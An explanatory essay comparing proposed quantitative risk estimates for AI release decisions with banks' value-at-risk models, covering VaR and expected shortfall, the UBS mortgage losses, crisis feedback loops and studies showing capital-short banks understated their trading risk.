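# Quantitative AI risk models and the failures of bank risk metrics before 2008

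## What a risk number is for, at a bank and at an AI developer

A quantitative risk model uses assumptions and calculations to estimate how much harm an activity could cause and how likely that harm is. Banks have run such models on their trading since the 1990s. Some AI developers, researchers and regulators now want similar models for general-purpose AI systems, so that release decisions are based on an estimate of the harm a system could do, such as the damage from cyberattacks that it makes easier. Risk here means the probability and severity of harm to people, a definition from safety engineering that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also uses.

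Banks and AI developers both use risk numbers to help decide whether to proceed, such as whether a trading desk may take on a position or whether a company should release a model. The party that hopes for approval usually produces the number. A bank calculates its own value-at-risk, and an AI developer tests its own model and reports the results. This makes sense because nobody knows the positions or the model better, but it leaves the estimate to people who gain when it is low. Banking has faced the problem of how far to trust such estimates for much longer than AI, where the problem is new.

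### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. Write L for the loss over the period and α for the confidence level, for instance 99%. Then:

VaR(α) = the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1 − α

This fixes what VaR is and leaves open how to calculate it. For that, the bank needs a view of how likely losses of each size are. The simplest view is that returns follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, around an average of zero. In that case:

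VaR(α) = z(α) × σ × V

Here V is the value of the portfolio, σ is the standard deviation of its returns, and z(α) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability 1 − α. At 99%, z is 2.33. If a portfolio is worth $100 million and its returns have a daily standard deviation of 1%, one standard deviation is $1 million, so the one-day 99% VaR is 2.33 × $1 million = $2.33 million. The bank should lose more than that on about one day in a hundred. Such a day is called an exception, and the bank should expect two or three in a year of about 250 trading days.

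VaR gives no clue to how bad an exception will be. Expected shortfall does: it is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. For normal returns the formula is:

ES(α) = σ × V × φ(z(α)) / (1 − α)

where φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. At the 97.5% level z is 1.96 and φ is 0.0584, so the expected shortfall of the same portfolio is $1 million × 0.0584 / 0.025, or about $2.34 million. That is almost exactly the 99% VaR. As long as the bell curve holds, it hardly matters which of the two a bank reports.

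The choice between value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall matters a great deal when losses don't follow a bell curve. Suppose a trader sells protection against a rare event, and the position loses nothing on 199 days out of 200 and $50 million on the remaining one. The chance of any loss is 0.5%, which is below 1%, so the 99% VaR is zero. The $50 million losses make up a fifth of the worst 2.5% of days, so the 97.5% expected shortfall is $10 million. Many AI risks may look more like this position than like a portfolio whose losses follow a bell curve. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the risk of improbable, high-impact events is hard to estimate, and that such events may be typical of AI.

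### What the figure decides at a bank

Banks use VaR primarily to limit trading. JPMorgan Chase's *Management's discussion and analysis*, part of the bank's annual report for 2025, describes VaR limits for the whole firm and for each line of business. When a business breaches its limit, the risk department consults senior managers, and either the business cuts its risk or the managers temporarily raise the limit. The bank's 95% VaR averaged $40 million that year, and its losses exceeded the previous day's VaR on 12 of 259 days, compared with the 13 expected at that level.

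VaR also sets part of the capital requirement, the minimum funding from owners that a bank must hold against losses. The rule dates from 1996, when the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from the major economies agree on common standards, allowed banks to use their own models to calculate this part, as the industry had asked. According to the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), a bank had to calculate VaR daily at the 99% level, for price moves over ten trading days, using at least one year of data. This part of its capital requirement was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the preceding sixty business days.

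If daily returns are independent, the ten-day VaR for the $100 million portfolio is the one-day VaR times the square root of ten, or about $7.4 million. The capital requirement is three times that, or $22.1 million. Each dollar cut from the average one-day VaR therefore lowers the requirement by about $9.50, freeing capital to support other positions. Many banks and other commenters on the proposal thought the factor of three was too high, and some argued that the models were precise enough to need no factor at all, but the Basel Committee kept it. The required capital still proved too low in the crisis. In *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework*, the Committee conceded that the 1996 rules did not capture some key risks.

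Outsiders also saw VaR figures. In 1997 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to require banks and large companies to give investors figures on their market risk. According to the SEC's *Questions and Answers About the New "Market Risk" Disclosure Rules* (1997), VaR was one of three permitted forms, and a company could choose a different form for each portfolio as long as it described what its figures left out.

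### How AI developers decide now

AI developers mostly work with capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. They publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are their policies on severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual form as an "if-then commitment", meaning that if tests show a model has reached the threshold, the developer takes the measures it named beforehand. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all work this way.

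OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". The company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and it also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

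These are statements about ability. A test can establish that a model answers difficult questions about pathogens. How much harm follows also depends on other factors, including, according to Koessler and colleagues, how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well prepared society is. The vocabulary can obscure the difference between ability and harm. In 2023 OpenAI called its own levels "risk thresholds", although it defined them by what a model can do. At least one developer starts from outcomes. Under its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer assesses how far a model would "uniquely enable" a specified threat. That is closer to harm, but the quoted definition contains no probability and no amount of damage.

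Capability thresholds are also getting harder to apply. During 2025, several developers said they could not rule out that a new model had crossed one. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy change log that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Later that month the company rewrote the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The new version keeps a table of capability thresholds but separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also makes risk numbers part of official policy at a leading AI company by adding Risk Reports, which Anthropic writes itself and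 which, according to the log, "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

### What a risk estimate would add

A risk threshold is a level of estimated harm, in probability and size, above which a system should not be released. Other industries have long used them. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one such event in 114,155 years of continuous flying. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a threshold that limits the increase, in percentage points, in the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage.

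An invented case makes the difference from a capability threshold plain. Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 200 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $4 million of damage with each success. The expected damage is $40 million a year. An AI model raises their success rate to 8%, and the expected damage to $64 million, an increase of $24 million. Now the developer adds safeguards that block half of the gain in success. The increase falls to $12 million. The underlying model is exactly as capable as before, and its score on a hacking test with the safeguards switched off has not moved. A capability threshold tells the developer that safeguards are due, while the estimate also shows what they achieve and how much harm remains. (Building such an estimate from real evidence is much harder than this multiplication suggests.)

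Numbers in a common unit also let people compare risks. A developer that sets one threshold for hacking and another for persuasion, each by feel, may accept far more expected harm from one than from the other without noticing. Numbers also make it easier to see when a forecast is wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If real-world damage then stays flat, its builders know the model needs fixing, whereas a forecast of a "significant" increase could fit almost any outcome.

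The case against relying on risk estimates is that nobody can yet produce them reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, so most of the inputs come from modelling and expert judgment. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know their models and how people use them, and governments, which know more about attackers. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, but for these reasons they recommended in 2024 that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk estimates to help set them. That seems a fair reading of the evidence they had. It still matters who produces the estimates, though, because an estimate used to set a capability threshold affects what the company may release.

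### The approval incentive

The approval incentive is the gain that those who produce or commission an estimate get if the project goes ahead. Let G be that gain, H the expected harm, and s the share of the harm that would fall on them. They are better off with approval whenever G is greater than s × H. Someone deciding for the public would compare all of H with the project's benefits to everyone. If a company stands to gain $100 million and would bear 5% of the harm, approval pays for the company until the expected harm reaches $2 billion. The company therefore profits from a low estimate that wins approval when the expected harm is high enough to make the project a net loss for society but still below $2 billion.

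The definition covers an outside consultant the developer hires, if the consultant's future contracts depend on the answer. It describes what someone stands to gain or lose and implies nothing about how anyone behaved.

Banks and AI developers differ most in the share s. A bank that understates its trading risk loses its own money first, even if others pay once the owners' stake is gone. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, points out that some of the most important harms from AI fall on society at large and not on the company that built the system. Lawsuits and a ruined reputation would make the company bear part of the cost, but perhaps only a small part. Competition also raises G. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace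 and the world could end up less safe. Even someone who sincerely believes this may find a high risk estimate inconvenient.

Banks and AI developers also gain from lower risk estimates in different ways. Any reduction in VaR saves a bank some capital, so the bank always has a little to gain. A developer with a fixed risk threshold for release gains nothing from a lower estimate until the estimate falls below the threshold, and then gets the whole benefit at once. The pressure to lower estimates should therefore be greatest when they land just above the threshold. Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing a threshold in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but strengthens its motive to find less risk. They warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty of the process to get the results they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

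### Three ways a number can be wrong

An honest error is one that the same people would have made even if they had nothing to gain from it. The Basel Committee listed several sources of such errors in 1996. Large price moves are more common than the bell curve implies, volatility and correlations can change abruptly, and end-of-day positions miss the risks that traders run during the day. Honest errors need not cancel out across banks, because if the whole industry assumes a bell curve, every bank will understate extreme losses.

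Selective use of discretion is harder to identify. Every model requires choices, several options are often defensible, and a modeller can pick one because it gives a lower figure. For the $100 million portfolio, suppose the daily standard deviation is 1% over the past year, which was calm, and 1.5% over a longer history that includes a turbulent period. The one-day VaR is $2.33 million using the past year and $3.49 million using the longer history, and the capital charge is $22.1 million or $33.1 million. A bank can defend the shorter history by arguing that it responds faster to changes in the market. The Committee saw merits in both, but warned that a short period could produce a very low figure if it coincided with an unusually long calm. A modeller can favour lower figures without lying, and may not even notice the pattern in their own choices. An AI estimate leaves at least as much room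 for discretion, including over which attacks to count and which experts to ask.

Falsification means reporting something known to be untrue, such as entering a standard deviation of 0.7% when the data give 1%, leaving a losing position out of the system, or changing an expert's answer after the interview. It breaks existing rules, and an investigator with access to the records can prove it. Better data and methods reduce honest error but do little to stop someone from choosing a method because of the result it gives. An auditor can confirm that every input is genuine and still miss this selective discretion entirely.

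Readers can rarely tell from the figure alone which of these is behind it, or whether anything is wrong. In April 2025 JPMorgan Chase refined the historical data used in one of its VaR models, to reflect the risk of certain loans more appropriately. The bank disclosed that if it had used the refined data from the start of each year, its average VaR would have been $1 million lower in 2025 and $2 million lower in 2024. Banks routinely make such changes, and nothing in the disclosure suggests a bad motive. But a shareholder who reads it cannot check whether the bank also considered changes that would have raised the figure, or what happened to them.

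## How value-at-risk understated risk before 2008

Derivatives dealers developed VaR in the 1980s and early 1990s, as GlobalCapital's *Limitations Of Value At Risk & Introducing Conditional VaR* recounts. A dealer could hold thousands of contracts on interest rates, currencies and shares, and managers wanted a single figure for comparing the risks of different traders. In 1994 J.P. Morgan published its method as RiskMetrics and provided free the volatilities and correlations other firms needed to use it. In 1996 the Basel Committee's rule on banks' own models also made VaR part of capital regulation.

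VaR understated risk before the 2008 crisis for five reasons. Some were statistical weaknesses that data covering a longer period would have reduced, but others had little to do with statistics, and a better formula would not have helped.

### Losses beyond the cutoff

A position with rare, large losses, like the protection seller's in the previous section, can have a VaR of zero, yet combining two such independent positions can produce a large VaR. Suppose a position has a 0.8% chance of losing $100 million on any day and otherwise loses nothing. Its 99% VaR is zero, and so is that of a second, independent position of the same kind. But a bank that holds both has a 1 − 0.992² ≈ 1.6% chance of losing at least $100 million, so the VaR of the pair is $100 million. If the bank had instead doubled the first position, its VaR would still be zero, although it could lose $200 million in a day. A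 VaR limit can therefore give a trader an incentive to concentrate risk in one position instead of spreading it across several.

Expected shortfall in this case is lower for two independent positions than for one doubled position, as it should be. On the worst 1% of days, the single position loses $100 million four-fifths of the time and nothing otherwise, so its expected shortfall is $80 million. Expected shortfall is $160 million for the doubled position and about $101 million for the two independent positions.

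Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, turned this kind of objection into a general test. They called a risk measure "coherent" if it has four properties. Doubling a position doubles its risk. Adding cash lowers the risk by the amount of the cash. A position that always does at least as well as another is no riskier. And the risk of two positions together is never more than the sum of their separate risks:

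risk(X + Y) ≤ risk(X) + risk(Y)

VaR has the first three properties but lacks the last, called subadditivity. Heath, one of the four co-authors, said in a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk* that, as a result, VaR can discourage diversification and a firm cannot use it to divide a risk limit among its activities. In the example, two desks could each report a VaR of zero while the bank as a whole had a VaR of $100 million.

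How often VaR's lack of subadditivity matters depends on what the bank holds. Reviewing the evidence in *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2001), the economist Jon Danielsson thought it might not be a serious flaw, because VaR and expected shortfall rank projects in the same order far enough into the extremes. He was more worried that a bank could buy some options and sell others to push losses past the 99% cutoff, which lowers reported VaR while making the worst losses larger. Positions with rare, large losses also have losses past the cutoff that VaR misses, even without options, and banks held many such positions by 2007.

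### Short and calm histories

A bank that estimates volatility from a calm period gets a low VaR, and in RiskMetrics the period was very short. Each day's estimate of the variance, the square of the standard deviation σ, came from the previous day's estimate and the previous day's return r:

σ²(today) = 0.94 × σ²(yesterday) + 0.06 × r²(yesterday)

Under this rule, the weight on any one day halves in about 11 trading days, and the latest 75 days carry 99% of the total weight, so a crash has almost no effect on the estimate within four months. Other banks used data from a longer period, often about a year, according to *The Turner Review* (2009), an examination of the causes of the crisis by Adair Turner, then chair of the UK's Financial Services Authority.

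Even a year is short compared with the swings in market volatility. Danielsson found that the daily volatility of US shares had moved between 0.5% and almost 2% within a few years. A rise from the bottom to the top of that range would nearly quadruple a bank's VaR even if its holdings stayed the same.

A year of data also includes only two or three days beyond the 99% cutoff, which gives very little information about bad days. The Basel rules required estimates of ten-day losses, but a year contains just 25 separate ten-day periods, and Danielsson put the minimum for a direct estimate at 3,000 days. Banks therefore multiplied their one-day estimate by the square root of ten, about 3.2, which is correct only if daily returns are independent and follow the same normal distribution. Danielsson thought one could plausibly argue for a factor of 1.5 or 6 instead.

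Assuming a normal distribution understates risk most for extreme losses. Under that assumption, a daily loss of seven standard deviations should happen about once in three billion years of trading. The Turner Review noted that prices in the crisis often moved by amounts that were almost impossible according to the models, even those built on longer histories. Using ten years of data would have helped, but probably not enough.

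These errors included both overstatements and understatements of risk. Danielsson tested standard models on daily data from the 1990s by dividing the number of exceptions by the number expected, so that a perfect model would score 1. The bell-curve model scored between 0.37 and 2.18, depending on the asset and the length of the history. Every method he tried overstated the risk of bonds and understated the risk of Microsoft shares. Later, in a column that Yves (2009) reprinted in *The myth of the riskometer*, he reported that the VaR of IBM shares, about the easiest case, was accurate to roughly plus or minus 30%. According to Macrosynergy's *The risks in statistical risk measures*, a summary of his work with Chen Zhou, a reliable estimate would need half a century of daily data.

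Value-at-risk estimates were imprecise in general, and they were too low before 2008 because the preceding years had been quiet. Comparing several models would not have exposed the problem, since agreement among models built on the same quiet history is weak evidence that any of them is right. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2017), in *Model risk of risk models*, found that different models give similar readings in calm periods and disagree sharply once markets are in distress.

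### Correlations that rise in a crisis

Diversification lowers VaR because some positions gain while others lose. If a bank splits a portfolio equally between two markets with the same volatility σ and a correlation of ρ, the volatility of the whole is:

σ(portfolio) = σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

The correlation ρ rises when markets fall, which is when it matters most. Danielsson cited work by Erb and colleagues (1994), who calculated monthly correlations separately for rising and falling markets. The correlation between the United States and Germany was 8.6% when both markets rose and 52% when both fell. If returns followed a bell curve centred near zero, the two figures would be about the same.

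For $100 million split between two such markets, each with a daily volatility of 1%, the higher correlation raises the 99% VaR from $1.72 million to $2.03 million. That error is tolerable, but it grows with the number of holdings, because a bank that spreads its money widely depends more on diversification. With very many markets and the same two correlations, VaR would be about two and a half times as high in the falling market, even if volatility did not rise.

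Mortgage securities were more sensitive to the correlation between defaults than almost any other asset a bank could own. To create a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a bank pools debts, often securities backed by mortgages, and sells claims on the pool in slices called tranches. Losses hit the bottom tranche first. The top tranche loses money only if a large share of the pool fails, so its safety depends mostly on how likely the debts are to default together.

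Banks and rating agencies commonly answered that question with the Gaussian copula, a formula that the actuary David Li brought into credit markets in 2000. In its simplest version, every borrower's fortunes depend partly on a shared factor M, the state of the economy, and partly on private luck. Both follow bell curves. If p is a borrower's average probability of default and ρ the correlation, the probability of default in a given state of the economy is:

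P(default given M) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × M) / √(1 − ρ) )

Here Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. In a large pool of loans with an average default probability of 5%, an economy so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand periods (M = −3.09) causes about 16% of the loans to default if the correlation is 5%, and about 52% if it is 30%. If lenders recover half of each bad loan, the pool loses 8% in the first case and 26% in the second. A tranche that takes losses only after the first 20% is therefore untouched at the lower correlation but takes heavy losses at the higher one, even though the average default probability is the same.

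In *Blame the models*, a 2008 column, Danielsson wrote that rating agencies had treated mortgage defaults as fairly independent, often using data that covered too short a period to include a recession, although defaults become highly correlated in downturns. He also pointed out that AAA-rated notes from investment vehicles filled with such debt paid two percentage points more than AAA corporate bonds. He suspected that many buyers understood why and went along with it. Some of the extra return may have compensated buyers for holding notes that were hard to sell, but anyone who compared the two returns could have seen the gap.

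### Risks outside the model: UBS

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion on US mortgage-related securities in 2007 and the first half of 2008. Its regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, investigated and confirmed the bank's own findings in *Subprime Crisis* (2008). About half of the write-downs came from "super senior" CDO tranches, which ranked above even the other AAA-rated tranches. They paid too little to attract outside investors, so UBS kept the ones it created. By the start of the crisis it held $50 billion of them.

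A holding of that size barely showed up in the risk figures, for two reasons. UBS explained one of them in its April 2008 report to shareholders. The AAA rating determined which five-year price history went into the VaR calculation, and those prices had moved very little, so even unhedged tranches added little to VaR.

Netting also hid risk. When UBS had bought protection on a position, its systems treated the position as hedged and dropped it from the totals that senior managers saw. Some of that protection covered only the first 2–4% of losses. If a $1 billion position with 3% protection fell by 30%, the hedge would pay $30 million and the bank would lose $270 million, even though the reports had shown the position as zero. The Commission wrote that super senior CDOs, viewed as "VaR neutral", had "disappeared from the radar screen".

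Nobody could easily have corrected this understatement of risk from inside the system. UBS's data did not record the borrowers' credit scores or the year lenders made the loans, and did not distinguish a CDO from a simpler asset-backed security. The bank assumed it could sell its mortgage securities within a month at an acceptable price. It also bought protection from specialist insurers without allowing for how those insurers would weaken as the CDOs they insured lost value. In August 2007 its positions in the US mortgage market came to 173.8 billion Swiss francs on one side and 66.1 billion on the other, yet UBS had never recognised them as one large bet on the American housing market.

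Stress tests, which estimate losses in a specific bad event, were supposed to catch what VaR missed. But UBS based both its stress tests and its VaR figures on the same five years of "relatively positive growth", according to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. The Commission found that UBS had considered harsher assumptions and rejected them as unrealistic.

Capital requirements were low because VaR was low. In *The myth of the riskometer*, Danielsson quotes Philipp Hildebrand of the Swiss National Bank as saying that the two large Swiss banks were among the best-capitalised large international banks by risk-based measures but among the worst by simple leverage, which compares capital with total assets without adjusting for estimated risk.

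The Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken excessive risk to raise their bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. It noted that the people in charge kept adding super senior CDOs in the second quarter of 2007, which suggests they believed their own figures. The Economist's *Wealth Mismanagement* (2008) accepted that the assurances inside UBS were given in good faith, but saw a clear incentive to set doubts aside while revenue was rising. The bank tended to choose cheap hedges that covered a small part of a position over expensive ones that covered all of it.

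The Commission made inquiries of its own but built on an investigation by UBS's lawyers, and it noted that UBS had not tried to weigh the causes against each other. The case is strong evidence that a VaR system can miss a bank's largest exposure, but it doesn't show how much UBS would have lost with a better system. An AI risk estimate that adds up harm across scenarios has the same weakness, because it counts the harm from any omitted scenario as zero.

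### When everyone follows the same measure

The failures described so far would have occurred even if only UBS had used VaR, but Danielsson's main objection was to its use by many banks. Unlike weather forecasters, who don't affect the storms they study, banks trade on their measurements of market risk, and if enough banks do this, their trades change the risk they were measuring. He and Hyun Song Shin called this endogenous risk, meaning risk that market participants create by reacting to each other.

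VaR is proportional to volatility, so a desk at its VaR limit must shrink its position when volatility rises. Danielsson reports that the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40 during the Russian debt crisis of 1998. To stay within an unchanged limit, a desk would have had to sell 60% of its holding. One desk could do that without much trouble, but when many banks with similar models and limits sell together, prices fall, volatility rises further, and the banks must sell again to stay within their limits.

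Danielsson saw an earlier spiral of this kind in the stock market crash of 1987. Many institutions had adopted portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling futures as prices fell to cap losses. It worked until they all tried to sell at once. Regulation played no direct part in that crash, so such a spiral can start without a capital rule, though he argued that a uniform rule makes one more likely. His evidence, two episodes and some theoretical models, is enough to establish a plausible mechanism but not to measure how much of any crash it explains.

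Lenders added to the spiral in 2007 and 2008 by raising the safety margins on secured loans, which they set partly from credit ratings and VaR-style measures of volatility. According to figures in the Turner Review, a borrower who pledged asset-backed securities had to fund 3–5% of their value with its own money in April 2007 and 50–60% in August 2008. A fund with $100 million to put in could hold $2.5 billion of securities at a 4% margin but only about $180 million at 55%, so it would have to sell the rest.

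The feedback also operates in good times, when it is harder to notice. Low measured risk encourages banks to take larger positions, which keeps markets busy and calm for a time and keeps measured risk low. Danielsson (2022), in *Perceived and actual risk*, describes measured risk and underlying risk as negatively correlated. The Turner Review likewise concluded that VaR measures showed low risk in the spring of 2007, when the danger to the whole system was very high. Danielsson has since become more pessimistic about remedies. In *The One-in-a-Thousand-Day Problem* (2024), he argues that banks under extreme stress switch from seeking profit to seeking survival, so statistics from normal times cannot predict their behavior, and that no regulation can remove this survival instinct.

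Like traders, and unlike the weather, criminals who misuse an AI system can adapt. Once a safeguard blocks their methods, they can switch to others, and an estimate based on their earlier behavior may then be wrong.

### Is a flawed number better than none?

Nassim Taleb and Philippe Jorion had argued over most of this ten years before the crisis. Taleb, then an options trader, attacked the use of engineering methods in finance in an interview with Derivatives Strategy, *The World According to Nassim Taleb* (1996). Jorion, a finance professor who wrote a leading book on VaR, defended the measure, and Taleb (1997) replied in *Against Value-at-Risk*. By Taleb's account, they agreed on many core points. Jorion wanted to supplement VaR with other methods, while Taleb wanted banks to suspend the version then in use as "potentially dangerous malpractice".

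Taleb objected to VaR, not to measurement in general. He thought nobody could estimate the probability of rare, large losses well enough to put it in a single figure, and that a figure would lead untrained people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. He said he had frequently seen portfolios of about 75 securities move by seven standard deviations or more, including in quiet markets, but he offered no data. He also predicted that after a disaster bankers would use VaR as an alibi, to show that they had been diligent and that the event had been unforeseeable.

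Taleb proposed replacing VaR with lists of scenarios that gave the loss in each but no probabilities, along with checks that needed only simple arithmetic. For example, if a firm has borrowed so much that its assets are ten times its own funds, a 10% fall in their value ruins it, which is clear without estimating a probability. Jorion's side had argued that VaR would have prevented the derivatives losses of Orange County and Procter & Gamble. Taleb answered that those were cases of extreme leverage, which a clerk could have caught with simple arithmetic.

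In *Take a chance on this*, a later review of a book by Taleb, Jorion (2001) conceded that recent data cannot measure infrequent risks. But he saw no difference between Taleb's scenarios and the stress tests that banks already ran, and he noted that such tests are limited to the worst case someone can imagine.

The UBS case gives some support to both Jorion and Taleb. The bank's stress tests failed along with its VaR, as one would expect from Jorion's point about imagination. But the Commission concluded that a ceiling on the face value of super senior CDOs, which most business lines lacked, would have counterbalanced the weakness in the VaR figures. UBS had also repeatedly discussed hard limits on the growth of its balance sheet but put them off until mid-2007, partly because it trusted its existing risk controls. A rough VaR figure is probably better than nothing for comparing trading desks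 from day to day, but UBS's confidence in its figures helped prevent it from adopting a simpler limit that would have worked, which is close to what Taleb feared.

The Turner Review took a position between those of the two men. Under the heading "Misplaced reliance on sophisticated maths", it concluded that complex models had given false assurance, so that people felt safe ignoring plain warning signs such as rapid growth in lending. It called for much longer data histories and for stress tests that include how other banks would react. Regulators later changed the capital rules as well. The review also questioned whether, even with more data, the past gives any reliable probabilities for social and economic events, or whether some of what banks called risk was uncertainty that nobody can put a number on.

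RiskMetrics Group (2009), the company that grew out of J.P. Morgan's system, objected that the Financial Services Authority was rejecting VaR for some wrong reasons and that VaR was still useful for measuring short-term risk. The company sold risk software, so it had a commercial interest in defending VaR, but the objection is reasonable because a one-day measure was never designed to show whether a bank would survive a collapse in house prices. The Turner Review itself called VaR only one of many factors in the crisis, alongside heavy borrowing, poor ratings and inadequate capital rules.

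### Who saw it coming

Specialists had published most of these criticisms well before 2007. The Basel Committee had acknowledged several of them in the year it approved the models. Artzner and colleagues had addressed losses beyond the cutoff by 1999. Danielsson set out the feedback problem in 2001, and Danielsson (2003) warned that Basel II, the next international agreement on bank capital, could make the financial system less stable. Yet the official view was still confident in April 2006, when the International Monetary Fund wrote that spreading credit risk among many investors had made the financial system more resilient (quoted in the Turner Review).

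Critics warned that a risk model could leave out something important, but they did not identify where the losses would fall. Few people outside UBS could have known that its model left out a $50 billion holding of top-rated mortgage debt. Some of the bank's own analysts published research on the worsening mortgage market and gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" But they did not expect AAA-rated securities to suffer, so they did not warn about the ones UBS was buying.

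## Evidence that banks bent their own risk numbers

UBS's managers seem to have believed their own figures, but the prospect of saving capital may still have influenced those figures, at UBS or at other banks. Selective choices are hard to detect at any one bank, so economists have looked for patterns across many. They compare banks that had different amounts to gain from a low figure but should otherwise have been equally accurate. Honest mistakes may be large, but there is no obvious reason why they would understate risk more at the banks with the most to gain.

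Most of these studies use a shortage of capital to measure the approval incentive. A lower risk figure reduces the capital a bank must hold, which matters little to a bank with plenty of it. A bank that is short of capital might otherwise have to sell assets or issue new shares when its share price is low.

### More exceptions at banks short of capital

A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but it should not have more exceptions. Counting exceptions therefore tests the accuracy of a bank's VaR regardless of how much risk the bank takes. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses VaR figures and exception counts from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Its main sample has 497 quarterly observations of individual banks from 2002 to 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so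 an accurate 99% VaR should produce 0.63 exceptions per quarter on average.

| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from an accurate 99% VaR | 0.63 |
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |

The average for the whole period looks acceptable only because it combines years with almost no exceptions and years with far too many. UBS, for example, had 25 exceptions in a single quarter.

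Any model built on calm years would have failed in 2007–2009, so the jump in those years is not evidence of motive. To look for a motive, Begley and his co-authors compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter, which removes lasting differences in modelling skill and market-wide shocks. When a bank's equity relative to its assets was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the quarter that followed. They measured equity from the balance sheet rather than using the regulatory capital ratio, because reported VaR is an input to that ratio and would have created a link automatically.

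A bell curve gives a rough estimate of the understatement this implies. A bank with 0.63 + 1.17 = 1.80 exceptions a quarter has them on about 2.9% of days. A normal variable falls more than 1.90 standard deviations below its average that often, whereas an accurate 99% VaR would lie 2.33 below. The reported VaR would then be 1.90 / 2.33, or 82%, of the accurate one. Begley and colleagues put the understatement at about 20%, which cuts the capital requirement for trading risk by the same proportion. That requirement averaged $1.67 billion at their banks in 2008, so the saving would be about $330 million. This is less than 1% of a typical bank's core capital, but about a tenth of what it paid in dividends that year.

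The link between low equity and exceptions was stronger where a bank had more to gain. It was mostly confined to banks whose trading was large relative to their equity, and it nearly doubled after a quarter in which the bank's share price fell by at least 5%. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, a one-standard-deviation shortfall in equity was associated with 4.35 extra exceptions. Reported VaR also followed past market volatility less closely at banks with little equity. This is consistent with banks choosing volatility inputs to their own advantage, though the statistical evidence on this point is weak.

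### Either side of a penalty line

Regulators penalize inaccurate VaR by subjecting a bank with five or more exceptions in a year to closer scrutiny and usually a higher capital requirement. A bank just below that threshold has a strong reason to report a cautious VaR and avoid another exception, while a bank already over it has less to lose from the next one because it has already incurred much of the penalty. But a difference of one exception is partly luck, so banks just above and just below the threshold should have about equally good models.

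Begley and his co-authors sorted banks by their exceptions over the previous three quarters. Banks with three or fewer could expect to finish the year below the threshold, and they averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter. Banks with four to eight could expect to finish above it, and they averaged 2.38. Among banks closer to the threshold, the averages were 0.50 for those with two or three past exceptions and 2.48 for those with four to seven.

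The comparison is clever, but it has only 24 observations above the line, against 392 below it. Exceptions were so rare in normal times that most of those 24 probably come from the crisis, when a bank with a poor model would have had many exceptions in one quarter and more in the next. When the researchers compared banks within the same quarter and controlled for their equity, the gap shrank from 2.1 exceptions to a little over one. But they found no comparable jump when they moved the line to other points, which supports their explanation.

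### Did the models simply get worse?

A bank could have both low equity and frequent exceptions without deliberately understating its risk. If it was badly prepared for a crisis, its outdated VaR model would produce frequent exceptions, and its heavy losses would reduce its equity. It would then look like a bank that had understated its risk to save capital.

Begley and colleagues answer that large banks update their models often, so a model should not stay out of date for long. The link still held when they dropped 2007 from the data to give banks time to adjust, and in a separate test that controlled for each bank's recent exceptions.

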